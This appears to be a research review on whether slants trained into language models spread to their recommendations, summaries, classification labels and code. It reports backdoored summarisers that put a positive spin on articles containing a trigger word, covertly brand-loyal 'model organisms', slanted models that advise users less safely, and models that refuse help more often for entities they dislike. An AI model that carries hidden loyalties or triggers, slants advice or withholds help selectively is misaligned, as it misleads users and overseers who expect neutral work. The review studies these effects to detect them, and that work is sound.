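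Diluting the data reduced the shift more than earlier work by Chen and colleagues would suggest. With one generic assistant example for every economics example, the left-tuned model kept about half its average shift. The right-tuned model kept an average shift of only 0.02 and still moved reliably in just two of the ten categories. Chen and colleagues found that a 2% share of slanted answers was enough to shift a model, but they used five times as many slanted answers, on openly political subjects, and their test prompt required the model to take a political position.

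Three further datasets imitate what a business might use. Two consist of 62 answers about business and finance, one leaning right and the other left, and they produced a shift about three-quarters as large as the academic economics data did. The third consists of 50 answers on personnel questions, and it moved GPT-4.1 to the left almost as far as the left-leaning economics data had. These answers are professional in tone but take sides. For example, one opposes a full return to the office because it would fall hardest on carers and disabled staff.

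Graham and colleagues repeated the work on Google's openly available Gemma-3 12B, with weaker results. On the judge's scores, the left-tuned model moved 0.09 to the left and the right-tuned one 0.04 to the right, but the balanced model moved further right, by 0.06, so the right-leaning content had no visible effect of its own. It did have an effect in the forced choices, where the share of left-coded picks fell from 39% to 32% after balanced training and to 21% after right-leaning training.

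### Sports teams and other languages

Some preferences do not spread in a recognisable direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One version was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. He asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

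Both models moved away from the original in much the same way. They supported gun rights more strongly, which is usually a conservative position, and also supported abortion, which is usually a liberal one. The original model gave gay marriage 9 out of 9 almost every time, while both new models occasionally gave it 1. Since opposite training data produced similar changes, the teams' region can't explain them.

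Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to voice opinions, or may have become less coherent. The second explanation has some support. When he asked the coastal model to justify a rating of 9 for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

The music data may have worked better because they contain more than names. When recommending songs for children, the conservative version chooses ones whose lyrics "aren't filthy", which expresses an attitude as well as a taste. A bare list of teams gives a model much less to generalise from. But the two experiments used different models and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

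A slant can also spread from one language to another. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi3.5-3B to agree or disagree with sentences from English-language election manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They trained one version of each model towards the left and another towards the right, using 20,000 examples for each version.

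Weeber and colleagues tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi3.5-3B showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama3.1-8B showed only one, on the welfare state, in its right-trained version. The training made some answers harder to use. In French, for example, the share that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 98% to 87%. The test covered only widely used Western languages, so the result may not hold for languages that are rare in the training data.

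### Tasks other than giving an opinion

In nearly all of these tests, researchers ask a model what it thinks or likes. Weeber and colleagues come closest to testing another kind of output. They trained models to agree or disagree, then had them write short opinionated statements on subjects such as privatisation and policing. The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning statements and the right-trained ones the least, so the slant reached free text. But it may have weakened when the format changed, because nearly all the models still wrote left-leaning statements, even though the right-leaning training had shifted the agree-or-disagree answers most. The researchers call these texts summaries, but they gave the models no article to summarise and asked for an opinion.

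Graham and colleagues ran a few tests that did not ask for views or tastes. On school mathematics problems, every model except the one trained on pseudoscience stayed within one percentage point of GPT-4.1's 94.6%. This shows that those models kept their ability, but answers to mathematics problems leave little room for a slant. In another test, 40 users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as stopping their insulin. A judge scored how firmly the model objected, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59 after training on supplement marketing and to 0.10 after training on pseudoscience. This could have serious consequences for users, but the output is still conversational advice.

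One test used 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The right-tuned economics model chose right, clockwise or starboard 54% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4.1 and 42% for the left-tuned model. Choices between east and west did not change. The most likely cause is an association between words, so the result would be hard to call political behaviour.

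Some of the pushy prompts ask for persuasive essays, for instance on the failure of multiculturalism, but in those the user picks the side. The music training set includes requests for recommendations, such as one for a song to play on a long drive, so a slanted song list from models trained on it would be behaviour they were trained to produce.

There is good evidence that a slant spreads from one topic to another, since the effect appears in several model families and in tests with and without an LLM judge. But none of these experiments had a model summarise an article, write a program or place an order, so they do not show whether a slant spreads from chat into other kinds of work.

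## Does a trained slant change what a model recommends?

Recommending is the part of an office assistant's work closest to giving an opinion. When the small firm's manager asks for a news site, a laptop supplier or a charity for the staff collection, the model has to choose one option over others, so a slant trained in chat could easily affect its answer. If carry-over is common, it should appear in recommendations before it appears in tasks like filling in a web form.

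If a model trained to praise a laptop maker recommends that maker's laptop, it is only doing what it was trained to do. A proper test needs a task less closely related to the training. For example, researchers might train a model on right-leaning answers about tax and then ask it to recommend a news site, or train it to speak warmly of a laptop maker and then ask it to plan the equipment for a new employee's desk.

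No known experiment has trained a slant into a model and then tested which news sources, vendors or charities it recommends, though one may exist. The closest study on news is *Polarization by Default* (Barrie, Bail and colleagues, 2026), which mapped the biases of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they select and rank content written by people. But the study did not train a slant into the models, so any bias came from their ordinary training. There is more direct evidence on personal advice.

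### Advice from fine-tuned models

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) asked many models for US policy recommendations on topics such as immigration and Social Security. Two of the models, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, had been fine-tuned on politically skewed text. GPT-4o mini labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the two models' recommendations mostly matched the slant of their training. But recommending what the government should do about immigration means giving a political opinion, so this is close to the behaviour the models were trained to show.

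Rozado's count of partisan phrases is a little more informative, because a model's vocabulary can reveal a slant even when the model takes no position. He collected two-word terms that one party in Congress uses far more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. Leftwing GPT clearly favoured the Democratic terms, while Rightwing GPT favoured the Republican ones only slightly. Rozado suggests the Democratic terms may be more common in everyday English, which would hide part of a rightward shift.

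The best direct evidence on personal advice comes from Graham and colleagues, whose model trained on supplement marketing objected less firmly when users described delusions or dangerous plans. The political models' scores on the same 40 prompts don't follow their politics. The base model scored 0.74, where 1 means full pushback. Training on academic economics answers raised the score to 0.82, whether the answers leaned right or left. After training on business and finance answers, the right-leaning model scored 0.51, the left-leaning one 0.73 and the balanced one 0.67. Right-leaning content alone doesn't seem to explain the 0.51, since the right-leaning academic model scored higher than the base model. The business answers may have taught a more accommodating manner, or the gap may be partly chance, since 40 prompts is a small test.

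The food-safety models gave worse advice on subjects far from food. On a scale from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous), the model trained on pseudoscience shifted toward credulous by 0.76 on pet care, 0.79 on hiring and 0.60 on financial decisions. When a user mentioned a guaranteed 400% return on a cryptocurrency, this model replied that the user's "higher self" had led them to the investment early. The wellness-magazine model shifted by 0.37, 0.47 and 0.23 on the same three subjects. For both models, the shift on financial decisions was about the same as in their answers about hobbies and games. The shifts on pet care and hiring were larger, but each of those categories has only ten prompts.

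A habit of selling can also spread to other topics. Graham and colleagues' supplement answers end by steering the customer towards a purchase. After training on 50 of them, the model ended an answer about landlords by asking whether the user wanted to join a "housing reading group". No training example made such an offer. This is only one reply, but it shows how a model could recommend something nobody had asked for.

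In all these cases, both the training examples and the test outputs were chat answers, many of them advice. The subject changed much more between training and testing than the kind of output did.

Models that could test this directly for brands already exist. In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, Shamsi released small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained to favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi covertly. Some favour the brand whenever a related topic comes up, and others only after a trigger. Shamsi built them so that researchers could practise detecting hidden loyalties, and the release includes no figures for recommendations. Asking one of these models to stock an office kitchen, or to choose between two catering firms that serve different drinks, would be a better test than asking it for a cola, which would prove little.

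### Brand preferences that nobody intended

Training on data that hardly mention brands can also change which brands a model recommends. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models mostly named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but mostly chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories, where it was often a specialist brand, such as DuckDuckGo instead of Google.

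To find out when this preference forms, Parikh examined three openly released models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B) whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. He showed each copy a list of three brands, began its reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each brand coming next. He then compared the brand that the 102 models usually pick with the one they usually name.

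Supervised fine-tuning on example answers left the balance between the two brands roughly unchanged. The next stage, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the share of the usual pick by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B.

The training pairs contain almost nothing that could have taught the models these brand preferences directly. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The brand the models came to prefer appeared first in three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. Preferences also changed on questions that didn't involve brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability that it chose pesto was 5% before supervised fine-tuning, 27% after it, and 67% after preference training.

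Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that rated the training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's data, so he looked at categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu initially favoured. Preference training moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14 points. He used a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so the comparison is approximate.

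If Parikh is right, a judge's preferences among chat answers can carry over into the student model's product recommendations, such as which shoes it picks. This would matter to the firm's manager because checking the training data for brand names wouldn't reveal the problem. But Parikh studied ordinary training, without a matched control trained on the same pairs with different judgements, so he can't tell which feature of the data caused the shift. The timing isn't entirely settled either. When OLMo 3 7B wrote its answers out in full, its picks changed at a later stage, during reinforcement learning.

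The small effect of supervised fine-tuning in Parikh's study doesn't mean that the method is safe. Graham and colleagues used it to shift GPT-4.1's tastes, but they trained on answers that all leaned the same way, while the examples in Parikh's supervised stage did not.

Web access might not correct this kind of preference. In a spot check, Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 about all 42 categories with web search available, and it never searched. It moved away from the usually named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did.

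### Where should the money go?

The most detailed comparison of what models say they prefer with what they advise comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two companies on 72 entities that a person might donate to. They don't name the models or the type of entity. They did not implant any preferences, so any the models had came from the companies' own training.

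First they measured the preferences. Each model saw every pair of entities five times and had to say which one had the most positive impact on the world. The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Since every entity started on 1,500, the calculation reduces to

score = 1500 + 32 × (wins − half the comparisons),

which is just a rescaled count of wins. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. To compare two rankings, the team used Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between an entity's positions in the two rankings, n is the number of entities and there are no ties, then

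ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

The two measures of preference had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Preferences had almost no relation to alphabetical order, so the models weren't just following a habitual order.

In separate conversations, a user then said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked the model which of two entities should get it. Another user asked it to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. The table compares each model's preference scores with its behaviour. Positive figures mean that the model favoured the entities it preferred. For refusals, this means that it refused less often when those entities were involved.

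| Correlation with stated preference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two donations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Refusals on reading questions | – | – | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

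The donation figures are very high, but the two questions are nearly the same, since anyone who thinks one organisation does more good than another will usually advise giving money to it. The request to divide $100,000 even included an instruction to give more to the more useful entities. The choice between two donations matched the preference scores slightly better than the two measures of preference matched each other. The donation advice therefore seems to be little more than the stated preference reworded.

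The user in the prompt also invited the models to take sides, by conceding that the decision was subjective and asking for an answer anyway. Slama and colleagues added this because the models often refused, and they acknowledge that it may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. They also made each reply begin with a statement of compliance, and repeated the request up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. The firm's manager would do none of this, and might get a refusal instead of a slanted recommendation.

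The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The team repeated the two-way donation question without the forced opening and counted how many attempts each entity needed. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less, and pairing two disliked entities produced more refusals than their separate effects would predict. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently, calling the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-liked quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the best-liked quarter.

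The extra refusals could come from caution instead of dislike. The entities at the bottom of the ranking may also be the most controversial, and developers train models to be careful with controversial subjects. Readers can't check this because the study withholds the entities' names. Either way, a user who asks about a low-ranked entity gets less help and may mistake the refusal for neutrality.

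Slama and colleagues compared different entities within one unchanged model, so even a perfect correlation would not show what happens to the model's advice when training changes its preferences. Fine-tuning on chat answers might raise an entity's place in both rankings, or it might only teach the model to speak well of the entity when asked. The researchers note that their results are correlations and suggest manipulating the preferences directly to test for a causal link.

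### Preferences and the quality of work

The link between preference and behaviour was much weaker when the models were not making a recommendation. In the reading test, the user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the answer was right. A model could favour an entity only by answering more accurately when that entity would receive the prize.

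Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate in those cases, though the difference met the team's threshold for significance only in a second, smaller set of questions. Models A and E showed no reliable pattern. Before the experiment, the team had decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general tendency.

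The differences were also tiny. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. Its correlation of 0.64 is a rank correlation, which measures how consistent an ordering is and ignores the size of the gaps. The two models' refusals also went in opposite directions, with Model C refusing more often for entities it preferred less and Model D for those it preferred more. Model C was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating when it preferred the entity less, although the request was otherwise the same.

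Slama and colleagues then gave the models a command line, Python and web search. The models worked on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Each task again came with a promised donation, either to one of the model's five favourite entities or to one of its five least favourite. Each model attempted every combination of task and entity five times, for a total of 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs per model. The model's preference for the recipient had no significant effect on success in either benchmark for any of the five models.

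The team compared only the extremes, which made any effect easier to detect, but they acknowledge that the test could not detect small effects. The sample-size formula from the discussion of measurement gives a rough estimate of its limits. On GAIA, the team compared 1,325 runs with another 1,325. If a model solves about half the tasks and the runs are independent, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points. For Cybench, with 400 runs on each side, the figure is about 10 points. Detecting Model C's difference of 0.6 points on the reading questions would take about 42,000 independent answers on each side. The agent results therefore make a large drop in effort unlikely, but the agent tests could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the reading test.

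Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override a weak preference once there is a task to complete. The results fit that explanation, but the tasks also had correct answers, so the models could not favour anyone without getting an answer wrong. By contrast, a model placing a supply order can choose either of two suppliers with similar terms and still do the job well.

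### Choosing a vendor

Pinkowish tested almost exactly this situation in *LLMs Play Favorites*. An imaginary company, Felloak, wants to buy access to a language model, and its procurement assistant must recommend one of four vendors (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese company Z.ai). In the basic version, the four proposals are identical except for the vendor's name. Pinkowish ran more than 5,000 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-120b.

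Pinkowish reports that telling a model who made it changes which vendor it recommends. In some trials the instructions named one of the four vendors as the assistant's creator, and for any given model three of the four possible names were false. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the change is an effect of prompting. A shift towards a falsely named creator can't come from a trained loyalty to the model's real creator.

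The trials without any statement about the creator are more relevant to the question of training. In these, both OpenAI models picked OpenAI unusually often, even though all the proposals were the same. Ordinary training must have left some association with the name, but it needn't be loyalty, since OpenAI may just be the vendor that appears most often in their training text.

Other studies also find that models favour their makers' products, though not all of them. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models rank their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justify, and that OpenAI's models show the strongest tendency. In Parikh's study, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Yet Google's models recommended Google's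 search engine and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

Small details of a prompt also change what a model recommends. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. Telling a model that it reported to a particular supervisor biased its advice towards that person's interests, even when its instructions were to be objective. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), product reviews that criticised the best option or praised a worse one raised five models' average probability of choosing the worse product from 9.1% to 19.9%.

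The effect of a prompt is a poor guide to how easily a trained slant would shift recommendations. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning examples had far more effect outside economics when they were used for training than when they were put in a prompt. But a model could also follow a lean stated plainly in its instructions and ignore one it picked up from chat answers about tax.

Pinkowish's set-up could answer this question for vendors if an experimenter replaced the statements about the creator with fine-tuning, and compared a model trained to speak well of a vendor in chat with a matched control. The experimenter would have to rotate the order of the proposals, as Pinkowish did, because GPT-5.4 mini chose the vendor listed last 40% of the time and the one listed second only 12% of the time. Pinkowish also ran versions in which the vendors differed in price and speed, or in which one proposal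 disclosed that the vendor kept customers' data indefinitely. Those versions would show whether a trained preference affects only choices between otherwise equal vendors or also outweighs a real drawback. If the control picked the vendor in a quarter of the trials, the experimenter would need about 1,250 recommendations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

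## Does a trained slant change how a model summarises or labels texts?

A recommendation has to favour something, so the firm's manager knows to be on her guard. But she expects a summary to be neutral. She usually asks for one because she hasn't read the original, so if the summary of the budget story is slanted, she has nothing to compare it with.

### How a true summary can lean

Suppose a story contains six facts that support a budget and four that count against it. A summary can be slanted even if every sentence is true. It might leave out more facts from one side, or put that side's facts last, where a hurried reader may miss them. It might quote a minister at length and a charity in half a line. Or it might say "welfare reform" where the story said "benefit cuts".

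A researcher can score each of these against the story itself. For the choice of facts, someone lists the facts and marks which side each one helps before seeing any summary. If the summary keeps three of the six supporting facts and one of the four opposing ones, its score is

3/6 − 1/4 = 0.25.

A score of 0 would mean that the summary dropped facts from both sides at the same rate. The story has more facts in favour of the budget, but the score measures only the lean that the summariser added.

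To measure order, the researcher records each fact's position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and checks whether one side's facts come later in the summary than in the story. Quotations are easier to score. If the minister supplies 60% of the quoted words in the story and 80% in the summary, the shift is 20 percentage points. To measure word choice, the researcher counts loaded terms in the summary that are not in the story, using a list like Rozado's partisan phrases.

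One lopsided summary is weak evidence of a trained slant, because good summaries leave out minor facts, and the minor facts in a story may all favour the same side. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's score with a matched control's on the same stories.

ROUGE-1, the usual automatic measure of summaries, would not detect most of this, because it is based on the words a summary shares with one written by a person. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the summary's words that occur in the human version and the share of the human version's words that occur in the summary, usually multiplied by 100. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) gives an example based on a news story about an escaped lion. An ordinary model's summary scored 47.6. A model altered to sound positive wrote "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa",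 and scored 48.5.

### Summaries trained to flatter

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted a summariser that would put a positive spin on any article mentioning a chosen name and behave normally otherwise. Nobody has a stock of flattering summaries about a new politician or product, so they couldn't simply train on examples. Instead they connected a second model to the summariser during training. They took BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, and trained it on BBC news articles and their summaries. They also made a copy of each article in which the trigger word, usually "Bolshevik", replaced one of the names. As BART worked out the probabilities of the words in its summary, a classifier trained on Yelp reviews scored how positive the probable words were. The training program then pushed down

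α × (error in summarising) + (1 − α) × (error in tone),

where α sets the balance between the two aims. Two smaller terms kept the summaries of trigger articles accurate and kept the spin out of all the others.

When the trigger word appeared, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. Without it the share was 40.3%, so the spin was confined to texts containing the trigger. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell by only 1.5 points. The effect varied with the name and the material. The rise was 29.5 points for "Mozilla", 8.4 for "David Attenborough", and only 2.5 on a larger collection from 38 news publishers. Some stories are too grim for any coherent summary to be positive.

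The training adjusted the summaries themselves, so this behaviour was trained in directly. The classifier also measures tone rather than slant, and a cheerful summary of the budget might still include every fact against it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing carry-over. They took a version of BART that had not yet learned to summarise and trained it to fill in missing words in news text, with a positive tone whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained it on summaries with no spin. The model still gave positive summaries of 47.6% of the articles containing the trigger, compared with 41.2% for the unaltered model. The test used more than 11,000 articles, so chance in the choice of articles can't explain the 6.4-point gap, although a second training run might have given a somewhat different figure.

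So a tone learned in one kind of output carried over to another, and it persisted through a full round of clean training on the new task. The rise was about a quarter as large as the rise from training the summaries directly. The model was tiny by current standards and had never been a chat assistant. The attack also tied the spin to a single trigger word, while the office assistant's slant has no trigger.

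### Labels

A model has less room to express a slant when it sorts texts into categories. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that where only one label is correct, a model can't be both accurate and slanted. A slant therefore has to appear as mistakes that affect one side more than the other. For example, a model that screens customer comments might miss more insults aimed at one group than at another.

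In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) looked for such a pattern in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words and that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. They continued its training on six collections of raw text: news articles and Reddit posts, each from the left, the centre and the right. The collections contained no questions or answers, and the researchers had filtered out hateful material. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most of the other shifts were much smaller.

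They then trained the original RoBERTa and the four left and right versions on the same labelled examples, some of hate speech and some of false claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the models differed only in their earlier training on partisan text. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes, such as hateful and not hateful.

Overall accuracy at spotting hate speech barely changed, with the best and worst partisan versions less than one point apart on each of two datasets. The gap was larger for spotting false claims. The original model scored 88.8%, the left-leaning versions 88.6% (news) and 87.8% (Reddit), and the right-leaning versions 86.5% (news) and 86.0% (Reddit).

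The breakdown by target is more informative. The first row of the table averages the scores for posts attacking Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, Jews, Asians, Latinos and women.

| Target of the posts | News, left | News, right | Reddit, left | Reddit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven groups, average | 89.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
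| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

For each of the seven groups, the left-leaning version scored higher than the right-leaning version trained on the same kind of source. That alone could mean that the right-leaning versions were slightly worse at everything. A slant should also make the right-leaning version better for some other groups. The right-leaning news version was better at spotting attacks on Christians, men and, very slightly, white people. The right-leaning Reddit version was better for white people, no better for Christians and clearly worse for men. Feng and colleagues summarise the results by saying that right-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, which fits the news versions better than the Reddit ones. The differences are only a point or two, and scores for single groups are noisier than overall scores.

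They report that, for false claims, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. In one of their examples, both right-leaning versions accepted a text quoting Donald Trump on record crime, and both left-leaning versions accepted one quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint. Both texts were false according to PolitiFact's labels.

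Combining the partisan models raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9%, more than two points above the best single model. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to mixing perspectives, but they give no figure for combining models with the same lean, and combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics.

Even a small effect on the labels is notable, because the partisan texts contained no labels and were followed by tens of thousands of neutral training examples. But the effect came from training on large amounts of partisan text. An office assistant is fine-tuned on a few hundred answers in its own voice, with no later training on the task that could remove the slant. Feng and colleagues also left the versions trained on centrist text out of the labelling tests, where they would have served as a control for the effect of extra training text in general.

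### Steering and role-play

Researchers can also make a model lean without any training. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three open models write from different political viewpoints and examined the numbers inside the network as they wrote. Similar viewpoints produced similar patterns, arranged roughly along a line. If h stands for the internal numbers at one point in the network, a simple formula can estimate the political position of the text from them:

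position ≈ w · h + b,

where w is the direction in which the numbers change as the viewpoint moves from left to right. To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of w to h while the model is running. The weights stay the same.

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tests whether a direction found by predicting DW-NOMINATE scores also affects other tasks. These scores place members of Congress from left to right according to their votes. Zhang steered a model along the direction in three tasks: detecting political bias in texts, simulating voting preferences, and rewriting biased texts to make them neutral. The direction generalised well to detecting bias but less well to simulating votes, and steering affected liberal and conservative outputs unequally. Zhang concludes that a model stores ideology in several partly separate structures.

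The result on detecting bias is another reason to distrust a slanted LLM judge, but given the voting result, we shouldn't assume that steering a model affects every task. Steering also doesn't show whether fine-tuning on economics answers would move the model's internal numbers in the same direction, which matters most for the office assistant.

Role-play has weaker effects on labels. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each told to adopt a libertarian or authoritarian position on the left or the right, or a centrist one. When the models detected hate speech, the role mattered less than which group was attacked or how large the model was. When they judged a text's sentiment towards a topic, agreement was highest with no role or a centrist one. The other roles lowered agreement whichever side they took, so part of the drop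 may come from playing any strong character.

### Models fine-tuned on politics

*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) is closer to the office assistant's case, because much of its training data consists of questions and opinionated answers. The researchers collected statements by American politicians and used GPT-4o to turn them into first-person answers such as "I believe the death penalty should be abolished". They sorted the politicians into five positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right, and fine-tuned three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B) separately for each position.

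The training also included ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and identifying the policy area of bills before Congress. A slanted manifesto from one of these models would therefore be something it was directly trained to produce. Sorting bills could have been a good test of labelling, since the correct labels came from congressional researchers and had no partisan slant. But Paschalides and colleagues used that task only for training and didn't check whether the left and right versions sorted bills differently.

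The researchers tested one task that was not in the training. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers turned its decisions into a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), using the method used to score real members of Congress. For comparison, they told the models that had not been fine-tuned which position to take.

| Model | Progressive left | Left | Centre | Right | Conservative right |
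|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, told its position | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, told its position | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3, told its position | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

All three fine-tuned models put the five positions in the right order without being told which one to represent. A slant trained partly through opinionated answers therefore carried into decisions about bills. Two features of the test weaken this evidence. Co-sponsoring a bill means endorsing it, which is still a way of giving an opinion. The prompt also named the sponsor's party, so a model could have backed its own side without using the bill's content.

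The figures also show that a questionnaire can be a poor predictor of the size of an effect. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works better than prompting. On one political questionnaire, the gap between the two most extreme positions was 28.5 points for fine-tuned models and 4.2 for prompted ones. But on the bills, the fine-tuned models had the smaller gap in all three cases. For Llama-3, it was 0.53, compared with 0.76 for the prompted version.

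Fine-tuning of this kind can also weaken a model's reasoning and accuracy, which can affect its summaries. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned towards a political side took on its views more effectively than models told to role-play that side, and wrote about opponents with less bias. But the fine-tuned models did worse on reasoning questions and gave more false answers on a test of common misconceptions. A reader could easily mistake the resulting errors in a summary for a slant.

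The audit by Korver and colleagues didn't include summarising, but one of its methods could be adapted to test it. Models completed sentences about 40 invented people, each described once as a liberal and once as a conservative, with every other detail unchanged. An experimenter could similarly swap the party names in a news story and check whether the summary becomes kinder or harsher. This would reveal a lean towards a party, but could miss a lean towards a policy.

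None of these studies trained opinions into a model through chat answers alone and then asked it for a neutral summary of the news. An experimenter could run that test by giving several hundred stories to the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics models that Graham and colleagues made, and asking each for a neutral summary. Raters who didn't know which model wrote each summary would then score it against the story.

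## Does a trained slant make a model write worse or less secure code?

The firm's manager could check a summary against the original story, but she can't check the code for her web form unless she can program. Even a programmer may miss a security flaw, because code with such a flaw usually still works. Suppose customers use the form to look up old orders. If the program pastes what they type straight into a database command, anyone who enters an order number will notice nothing wrong, but an attacker can enter a command instead and read everyone's records. A secure program sends the typed text separately from the command, so the database never runs that text.

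A slant could affect code in three ways. The model might make more accidental mistakes. It might sabotage code by adding a flaw where it could have written a secure version. Or it might become more willing to write openly malicious code, such as a program that steals passwords, when a user asks for it. An experimenter can detect accidental mistakes by counting flaws across many ordinary programs. Showing sabotage also requires evidence that the model can write the secure version but writes a flawed one for some users or purposes. Willingness to write malicious code can be measured only from the model's answers to malicious requests.

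### Training on online comments

The closest thing to a direct test concerns accidental flaws in code. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI and programming, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on comments from Google's Civil Comments collection, which human raters labelled for toxicity. One training set had 2,000 toxic comments, and the other, a matched control, had 2,000 benign comments of about the same length. Neither set contained code.

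Wu and colleagues count 17 variants of the two models, though their results list 16 fine-tuned versions and the two originals. Each one attempted HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, five times. The researchers then scanned the code without running it, using Bandit, which looks for known security problems, and Pylint, a general checker that also catches ordinary mistakes. They added the two tools' rates and called the total the vulnerability rate.

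They report that this rate rose by a relative 16% after training on benign comments and 34% after training on toxic ones. Llama's rate rose five percentage points, from 14.4% before fine-tuning to an average of 19.4% after training on toxic comments.

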